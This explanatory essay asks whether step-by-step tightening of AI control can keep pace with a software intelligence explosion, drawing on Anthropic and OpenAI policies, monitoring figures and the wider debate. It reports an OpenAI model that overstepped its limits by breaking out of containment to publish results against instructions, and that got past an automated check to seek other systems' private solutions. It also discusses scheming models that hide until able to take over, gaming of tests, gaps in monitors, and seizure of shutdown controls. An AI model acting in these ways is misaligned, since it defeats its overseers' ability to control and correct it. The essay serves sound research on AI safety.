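# Whether step-by-step tightening of AI control can survive a software intelligence explosion

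## What incremental AI control and a software intelligence explosion are

AI control means measures intended to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if the system's aims conflict with its developer's. The companies that build the most advanced systems mostly strengthen these measures in steps as capabilities rise, guided by tests and by things that go wrong, a practice called incremental tightening. A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at improving it further, without needing more hardware. Whether incremental tightening could survive such a period depends largely on how fast developers could strengthen control measures and how fast AI capabilities would rise.

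Suppose a company lets AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor) do a little more of its research every month. Its staff find a weakness in their safeguards and need three months to design, test and deploy a better one. At the present pace, the agents improve by three months' worth of progress in that time, and the new safeguard probably still suits them. Now suppose progress speeds up until each month brings as much as a year used to. The new safeguard would then arrive three years' worth of progress behind, designed for systems the company has long since replaced. These numbers are only meant to illustrate the worry.

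### Control, alignment and security

Control differs from alignment, which is the attempt to give an AI system the right aims. Control is for cases where that attempt has failed, perhaps without anyone noticing. The hardest such case is scheming, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals.

Information security, a neighbouring field, protects a company's code, data and trained models against thieves, spies and disloyal staff, while control also treats the company's own AI systems as possible adversaries. The two overlap a good deal in practice because an AI research agent is in much the same position as an employee. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that such agents have insider-level access to a lab's most sensitive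 code, data and models. An outsider who compromised one could subtly influence the AI systems it helps to build.

Controls vary by purpose. Monitoring means checking what agents do, either before an action takes effect or afterwards from the records. Access limits determine which data, tools and networks an agent can reach. Containment keeps an agent's work inside a closed environment, so that a harmful action does less damage. Human approval means that a person must agree to certain steps before an agent can take them. Stix and colleagues recommend combining several such layers, reasoning that each has gaps but that all of them will seldom have the same gap.

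Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released figures on how it monitors its AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system later reads the records and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Automated systems therefore already do nearly all of the monitoring. The figures cover only what the monitors checked and blocked, so they can't be used to work out how many harmful actions got through.

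As AI development speeds up, human approval is the first control to come under strain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are a fair example of tightening control in steps. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it temporarily shut down a service it used for training models, then restored it with significant new restrictions. On August 7 preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, a new model, might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and OpenAI moved work on the model into higher-security environments before any harm from those capabilities had come to light.

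### Why use inside the company matters most

Both of those changes concerned internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Public release, which people usually think of as the moment an AI system becomes a risk to others, matters less here, because a company can withhold a model from every customer and still use it to develop the model's successor. Companies have commercial reasons to use models this way, since AI researchers are their scarcest and most expensive staff.

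The most capable systems appear inside companies first, and Stix and colleagues think that some may never be released. A system used internally may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. If it schemes, it could use its work on AI research to influence later systems, including ones the company may rely on for safety research. Outsiders see very little of this. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that most could support a reading of "deploy" that goes beyond public or commercial release. These texts may therefore cover internal use.

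### Stages of automation

AI systems already do some of the research, and they can take on more of it in stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares these stages to a career. A junior employee carries out a task someone else has specified, a more experienced one is given a goal and works out how to reach it, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, offers a finer scale in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It split the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as deciding what to work on, writing code, running experiments and communicating results. It rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

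| Level | Label | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI helps with lookups or polishing; the work itself stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
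| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an index of its own research on this scale. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work is at "collaborates" or above. That leaves roughly two thirds of the research at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions. None of the work that Anthropic measured reached level 5. Anthropic rated itself using internal records, including Slack messages, on a scale that Epoch AI calls "quite subjective". The rise since February is large enough that some of it is surely real, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

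On September 6, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But according to the same post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated "researcher", which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

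These measures can't be converted into each other. Anthropic reports a share of work, while OpenAI describes what a system can do and backs this with counts of use. Neither measures the speed of progress. A lab in which AI leads a quarter of the tasks could be moving much faster than before or hardly faster at all, depending on whether those tasks were the ones holding it up. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* therefore ranks systems by how many times faster they make research labour once people have had time to adapt to them, perhaps six months. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company develops its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

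Most of the remaining evidence comes from the companies too. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "patchy, voluntary releases of information". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether automation helps capabilities more than safety, or whether oversight can keep up. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and the other sources agree.

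### The software feedback loop

Suppose the automation continues, and AI agents do the research that improves AI software. In this debate, software means everything about an AI system apart from the chips: training algorithms, AI-generated training data, refinements after the main training run, and methods for making better use of computing power when the system runs. The next system, trained on the same chips, is more capable, or needs so little computing power that the company can run more copies of it. It takes over more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

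Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish the software loop from two hardware loops, one in which AI could design better chips and one in which AI and robots could build more of them. The software loop has by far the shortest delays. They estimate that training a new frontier model takes about three months, and later refinements take far less. It takes many months to bring a new chip technology into factories and accumulate the chips in quantity, and years to build a new factory. They also expect the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data for automating them.

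This difference in delays is central to control. Progress that depends on more chips gives people time to react and leaves evidence, because someone has to order the machines and find electricity for them. Better algorithms can appear inside one company without that delay or evidence. Yet most proposals for governing AI focus on regulating hardware, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* observes. The paper, from the research organisation that also published Davidson and colleagues, warns that guardrails that were adequate at first could quickly become insufficient. The warning assumes only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, not a sudden leap in capability. Hardware still matters because researchers need computing power for their experiments, and OpenAI expects that it may become a tighter constraint as others ease.

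A feedback loop need not end in an explosion. If each doubling of research effort yields less than a doubling of results, progress speeds up when AI takes over the work and then slows again. Davidson and colleagues thought software research was about as likely as not to yield at least a doubling, leaving aside human bottlenecks such as regulation. But a single large speed-up might overwhelm safeguards that take months to repair, even if progress did not keep accelerating. Substantial acceleration might also come before full automation, a possibility that METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking.

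### From Good to the present debate

The argument dates to 1965, when it was made by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In a passage that Davidson and colleagues quote, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

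Good does not discuss in the passage whether each improvement is harder to find than the last, and most of the modern dispute is about that question. He also started from a machine already better than people at everything, whereas the present concern starts earlier, with systems that work under supervision and are plainly worse than their supervisors at some parts of the job.

By 2008 AI researchers were calling the sudden ascent "foom", a word from comic strips (Der Spiegel, 2026). The usual term now is recursive self-improvement, which companies use loosely. Some count any contribution by AI to making better models, and others only a fully autonomous process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the article that people have for years used one generation of models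 to help write the code for the next. It is clearer to use recursive self-improvement for AI systems helping to build better successors, and to call it full only when the process needs no humans. AI systems already help build their successors, but no company has demonstrated full recursive self-improvement.

Automated research could strengthen controls as well as strain them. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be a safety researcher, but says it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace. Companies decide how much effort goes to safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when work served safety and capability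 equally, it counted that work as capability work.

There are three positions on what companies should do. Supporters of incremental tightening want companies to keep strengthening controls as systems improve, because tests and failures of real systems show where protection is weak. Supporters of end-state design want companies to build protections from the start for the most capable system they expect, because lessons from incidents could come too late once the loop of AI improving AI speeds up. Others want to slow that loop until controls can keep up. Anthropic says it would do this if its global competitors verifiably did the same.

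## The case for tightening controls step by step

Supporters of incremental tightening accept that present controls might fail against a much more capable AI system, but they think developers will learn what controls it needs by working with the systems that come shortly before it. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It gives a new model to a few people under close monitoring, fixes what goes wrong, and then widens access. Anthropic has built a policy around capability thresholds, which are the levels at which it plans stronger safeguards.

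### What real systems reveal

The best-supported argument for tightening controls step by step is that AI systems fail in ways their developers did not predict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, gives an example. OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods and had let some staff use it under monitoring. When earlier models met a restriction in their closed environment, they usually stopped and went back to the user, but the new model often kept trying.

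In one evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its containment, then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark.

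On another occasion the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. An automated check blocked the first attempt, and the model found a way around it, telling the user in its comments that it was doing so. This exposed a flaw in the design of OpenAI's controls, most of which judged one action at a time. Over a task lasting hours or days, a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result no one would have approved. The company's existing tests had not captured this problem.

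OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It had found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the session and alert the user, and it made long sessions easier for users to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop if the command had not timed out.

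The company then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The loop of failure and repair worked here much as its supporters describe. But this was a fairly easy case, because the model did not hide what it was doing, the damage was small, and OpenAI could manage without the model while it made the repairs. The company gives no rates for the replay, which could not reproduce the original runs exactly, and no outsider has confirmed the result. OpenAI shut down its compromised training service the same day it published this account, so repairing the safeguards around one model had not secured the rest of the company.

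### Safeguards for systems nobody has seen

A company that designs protections for a future system has to guess what the system will be like. If it guesses wrong, it may spend years on protections that guard against the wrong thing. OpenAI's older controls had this problem in a mild form. They checked single actions, which made sense for assistants that worked in short bursts but much less sense once models worked for days.

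Anthropic has made and replaced several such guesses since 2023, and the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, records them. The early editions defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls. One original trigger for stronger safeguards was a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, having decided that the capability, at the level it first considered, did not call for the stronger safeguards. The same revision replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that models were far enough from each threshold, because the most accurate tests kept changing. In February 2026 version 3.0 dropped the lists of controls for future levels, which Anthropic had come to find "overly rigid". The policy now describes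 the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems, without prescribing how the developer reaches that point.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes this flexibility in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the old levels were meant to force Anthropic to act even when acting turned out to be expensive, and that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so if enough is at stake. In his view, readers should treat the new version as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

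Lists written years ahead go out of date, but a developer that rewrites its own rules as it goes may rewrite them to suit itself. Step-by-step control therefore seems to need someone outside the company to judge whether each step is enough. Anthropic agrees in principle, writing that third parties would probably be the best judges of which safety arguments are adequate.

### Using each generation to protect the next

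AI systems can also help make later systems safe, and a ban on using AI to improve AI might remove that help. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, makes this argument in "Iron Makes Iron", a November 2026 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He points out that every frontier AI company relies on AI to monitor its agents, strengthen its cybersecurity, and research alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He thinks that making AI safer without those tools would be far harder and perhaps impossible.

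Ball distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. In strong recursion, a technology could plan and develop its successor on its own, which as far as he knows has never happened. He thinks handing AI companies over to AI in this way is a bad idea, and he supports laws against it. But he sees no justification for banning weak recursion, which has driven technological progress for centuries.

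Ball applies the distinction between weak and strong recursion to METR's November study of Anthropic's pace. The study found that progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, but Ball suspects that people very often specify those tasks, following objectives that managers have set. He therefore reads the study as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion.

The distinction gives a sensible limit on how much authority to hand over, but it is much less useful for judging whether controls can keep up. A safeguard that takes three months to build goes out of date just as fast whether a person or a machine chose the research questions. Ball accepts that weak recursion could soon bring faster gains than any so far. For that case, he supports outside evaluators embedded in the largest companies, disclosure of incidents, rigorous cybersecurity and audits. These measures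 would make failures easier to see, but none would directly shorten the time needed to repair them.

It is also unclear how far to trust safety work done by AI. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments when they might also be good at manipulating evidence. Its answer is to hold such assessments to very high standards of proof. That is the right aim, but it means people must still be able to check the work, and the capacity to check it is already scarce. A further complication, which Ball himself mentions, is that alignment and interpretability research can also make models more capable.

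If safety work by AI is trustworthy, though, control might not have to last very long. Companies would need to contain each generation only until researchers, with that generation's help, had found alignment methods reliable enough to do most of the work of keeping AI safe. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include a similar shift. Under them, a developer may at first be able to argue that its models aren't capable of serious sabotage. As that becomes harder to show, the developer should draw on monitoring, restrictions and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive.

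The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows how long the controls would have to hold. Researchers would also have to recognise good alignment when they had it, and Anthropic notes that AI systems may be increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. An alignment method could appear to work when the system had only learned to pass the tests.

### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows what tightening by steps looks like as a written rule. The company introduced it in October 2024 and has revised it several times. Under the version in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also treats it as met if it finds a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

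- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI in the research.
- Automation can plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
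- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If, in a normal year, a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective computing power grows ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer moving at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold increase in a single year. The acceleration factor, a, is the number of months of progress at the earlier pace that now occur in one calendar month, so a = 2 when the rate doubles. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

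Under the July revision, AI would not meet the threshold if it sped up research a great deal but other sources of progress ran out, so that the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic excluded this case because the trend might continue, even though progress would be much faster than it would have been without AI. It wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

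The decision is reasonable for control, because safeguards go out of date as fast as systems actually change. But the threshold would miss a company that came to depend on AI for most of its research while its overall pace stayed the same.

### METR's review of the evidence

A threshold is useful only if a company can tell when it has reached it. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 concluded that there was very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research. In a review published in May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The reviewers would probably have disagreed if they had relied on Anthropic's original evidence alone. They were reassured by METR's own testing and by months of public use in which no one credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field.

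Models had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests that the results no longer distinguished one level of ability from the next. The company instead surveyed 16 of its staff, asking whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR objected that this could mean anything from no chance to nearly even odds.

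Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought that questioning only those who gave more worrying answers could bias the result, although it saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard. It also doubted that staff could judge such things well, since its own experiments had shown how badly people estimate AI's effect on their work.

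The objection that applied most broadly was that AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. AI might run and analyse every experiment while people still chose the overall direction, and a survey about replacing researchers would miss the effect on progress. The dramatic-acceleration test in Anthropic's current policy covers this case.

Anthropic's reply addressed only part of METR's review. METR expected the company to correct its description of the missing answer, so it removed one significant objection and one minor one when it updated the review. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the central argument. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it did not ask for redactions.

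The review is a good argument for outside scrutiny, since METR learned of the miscounted answer only through private correspondence with the company. It also raises a difficulty for threshold policies, because the tests may stop working just as the threshold nears, leaving the company to rely on its staff's impressions.

### From "not met" to "met"

Between July and November 2026, Anthropic published a series of judgements on its threshold, some about a single model and others about the company's overall pace of progress.

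| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic assessed | Its finding |
|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Does not cross the threshold |
| August | Models and progress covered by the Risk Report | Not met, with less confidence than before |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Research-automation risk low; well below its human researchers |
| November 2 | The company's rate of progress | May be met "imminently" |
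| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, with some uncertainty |
| November 10 | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Met |

The July and September findings come from system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic judged in July that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, and it reached a similar view of Mythos 5.1 in September.

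In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it was "less confident in this assessment" than it had been, according to SiliconANGLE. The company's best task-based tests had stopped being informative, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also reported signs that research was speeding up. It withheld one powerful internal model but did not slow its development work in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

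Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The measurement is far too uncertain for a gap of 0.03 to matter much.

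The November statements appeared in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compares its three versions. On October 26 Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time, and that it might imminently meet the threshold. Three days later METR released its study of the company's progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold.

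On November 10, Anthropic announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold, citing the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet it. The two findings are compatible because a model can be a poor substitute for a research team while the series it belongs to improves twice as fast as before.

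A company that uses forecasts can strengthen its safeguards earlier than one that waits for test scores, which show a faster trend only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the company's judgement. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not identified the future models it has in mind or said how much acceleration it expects from them. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's study. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

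### What the policy then required

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do at that point:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems;
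- assess its models systematically for signs of misalignment;
- become better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding them;
- publish Risk Reports on this work, with review by at least one independent expert party.

In May, Anthropic postponed the target for the first phase of its security research from May 15 to September 30 so that it could first put the resources into more general security improvements. It argued that this would do more for safety, and that may be true, but the new date was only six weeks before the company declared the threshold met.

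Anthropic recommends more than this for the industry as a whole. At this threshold, every frontier developer should be able to argue strongly that neither insiders nor even top-tier states could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't. Earlier versions of its policy promised to reduce the company's own risks to an acceptable level whatever others did, but Anthropic changed this because it feared that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

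Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it clearly leads, it will hold back development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at the same level has strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In other circumstances, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

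The policy doesn't make fully clear what the November determination triggered. Its firmest rule on external review applies to heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not. Read literally, that rule may not apply until a later model crosses the threshold, even though the company as a whole has met it. The commitment to delay when in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic will develop imminently.

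Anthropic may tighten the policy again. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering an update that would preserve human control. That limit is close to the line Ball draws at strong recursion.

### What the position depends on

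Incremental tightening works only if failures are visible. OpenAI could repair its safeguards because its model left a public submission and a plain account of what it was doing. A scheming system would try to leave no such evidence. Anthropic remarks in its policy that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage nobody had noticed. Developers who tighten controls in response to incidents can't learn from the ones they miss. A company must also be able to tell how fast it is progressing, and Anthropic has admitted to missing an acceleration before.

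The approach also requires companies to fix failed controls in time. Capabilities keep rising during the response lag between a control failure and an improved control. The safety margin is how much further they can rise before the existing controls become inadequate. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month repair uses up as much of the margin as a six-month repair would have before. A company can gain time by withdrawing the model, as OpenAI did, but only if it is prepared to do without it. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic's new policy no longer ensures that the company could pause in practice, and a pause would presumably become more disruptive as more research depends on AI.

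Finally, capabilities must not jump past the safeguards in a single step. If they rise gradually, the first serious failure probably comes from a system only slightly beyond what its controls can handle, so people can contain the damage and learn from it. OpenAI saw a small example of a sudden jump. Its earlier models had given up when they could not reach GitHub, but the next one found a way to reach it in about an hour. It used that access only to publish a faster way to train a small language model.

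## The case that step-by-step control would be outrun

Incremental tightening relies on failures that people can notice, survive and repair in time. Critics argue that companies can't count on such failures in a software intelligence explosion. They have four arguments, which people often run together:

- **Time.** Capabilities could rise further during one repair than the safety margin allows.
- **Silence.** A system able to defeat its controls might also be able to hide that it had done so, leaving developers with no incident to learn from.
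- **Irreversibility.** The worst failure would leave nobody able to apply its lesson.
- **Contamination.** A misaligned system that does AI research could weaken its successors and the safeguards around them.

A measure that addresses one of these may not help with the others. For example, a company that halves its repair time still can't fix a failure it never notices.

The most pessimistic critics are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with methods like today's would kill everyone. *The Problem*, which MIRI wrote independently of the book, also presents AI as an extinction threat. Other critics expect controls to fall behind but are less certain of the outcome.

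### Too little time to repair

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, warns that many safeguards that might work while AI improves slowly could become obsolete if an explosion began unpredictably. She thinks using weaker models to supervise stronger ones would also become less practical, presumably because the gap between them would widen.

In an example of how progress might speed up, Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then suppose that AI researchers raise this to nine times. That would fit two normal years' improvement into one (3 × 3 = 9), so the acceleration factor a is 2, although they call it a tripling of the rate of progress. A true tripling would make algorithms 27 times as efficient in a year (3 × 3 × 3).

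Faster progress could give staff more checking to do while leaving them less time for it. A single doubling might be manageable, but in a software intelligence explosion each system keeps helping to build a better one. The company has a strong incentive to use each new system immediately, which may leave too little time to examine it. The company also needs new tests whenever its models outgrow the old ones, as Anthropic's already have.

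Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) warns against expecting AI to stay near human level for long. It cites AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules, and the winner is known as soon as a game ends. In AI research, experiments take time and results are hard to judge, so AlphaZero shows that such rapid progress is possible in some fields, but not that it is likely there.

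The time argument doesn't depend on a scheming system or a sudden leap in capability. It is also the easiest of the four to check, because people can measure how fast capabilities rise and how long repairs take. The safety margin is much harder to estimate.

### Failures that leave no trace

The silence argument is that developers can learn only from the scheming systems they catch, which may be less capable than the ones they need to control. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI control, gives an example in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, OpenAI alignment researcher Boaz Barak's response to the book. Suppose scheming systems can reliably hide and wait once they reach 60 on an imaginary scale of capability, but can't take over until they reach 80. Developers could then study only schemers below 60, but their methods would have to keep working up to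 80.

Developers might also learn little about the schemers they missed from the ones they caught, because a system that hides badly may differ in other ways from one that hides well. Near the first level, developers couldn't tell whether a new training method had stopped the scheming or had made the system slightly better at concealing it. Greenblatt calls his example relatively pessimistic but "not totally implausible". He thinks researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance, though a software intelligence explosion might force them to do it very quickly.

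One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming thinks dangerous models would appear safe, because the rate of observed misbehaviour would fall to zero as models become more aware of their situation and companies give them more safety training. Companies also have commercial reasons to train away any misbehaviour they see, whether or not they fix its cause.

Barak finds such complete silence very unlikely, because AI systems would have to hide their intentions perfectly, across many copies, generations and companies, while still failing at other tasks. If alignment fails, he expects a series of growing failures well before any could threaten everyone. But he says people might explain these failures away, in which case humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

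This reply works well for today's systems. OpenAI's model described its own workaround to the user, and Anthropic's monitor blocks hundreds of actions a day. The reply is weaker for the range between 60 and 80 in Greenblatt's example, because the failures people see there would come from the systems that were worst at hiding them. Developers would also have less time in that range if progress were faster.

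We would also expect a clean record from both a safe system and a very capable schemer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no evidence could refute the wider case made by Yudkowsky and Soares. Barak asked his critics what findings would change their expectations, and one of them named two. The first was a near-zero failure rate on safety tests within the models' abilities, such as tests for lying and deleting a user's code. The second was a full understanding of how GPT-2 Small, an early and simple language model, works inside. Another participant warned against the first, since people who aim for zero will take any falling rate as progress. Only evidence about what happens inside a model can distinguish a safe system from a very capable schemer, and that evidence is much harder to get.

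### The failure no one can learn from

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish existential catastrophes, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, from recoverable ones. They argue that existential catastrophes must be prevented because nobody could learn from the failure afterwards. A company that improves its controls by reacting to incidents is safe from such a failure only if it learns enough from smaller incidents first.

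Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses spacecraft to illustrate the problem. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could update its software from Earth. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive an update to fix the mistake, and NASA never regained contact. An AI company would be in the same position if a system took over the monitoring and shutdown arrangements that staff needed to correct it.

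Yudkowsky's second example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tested the probe on the ground, learned from earlier missions and understood the physics extremely well. That helped but wasn't enough, because no test had reproduced eleven months in space.

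Yudkowsky and Soares think developers must align an AI system before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the alignment must still hold once it is. The online supplement to their book, reproduced in the discussion of Barak's post, compares this to testing whether a colleague called Bob could be trusted as dictator by giving him mock power over a town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople can still remove him, but that reveals little about what he would do with an army.

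Critics of this argument mostly accept that such a test would come and that people would get only one attempt at it. They disagree about how much people can learn from weaker systems before then. One participant in the discussion points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions need not matter. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, argues in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that each level of capability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, which preparation with weaker systems can substantially reduce. In his view, people face this risk repeatedly until either a catastrophe occurs or they can hand the problem to AI systems able to manage it. Greenblatt agrees that the dispute is about quantities and thinks the essay does little to settle them.

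Marks's description also implies that a step-by-step approach must avoid irrecoverable failure in every generation. If each new generation carried an independent 2% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one in twenty generations would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The 2% is illustrative, and better preparation would lower the risk. In an explosion, however, the twenty generations might arrive within a few years, leaving less time to prepare for each.

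### Research that weakens the next generation

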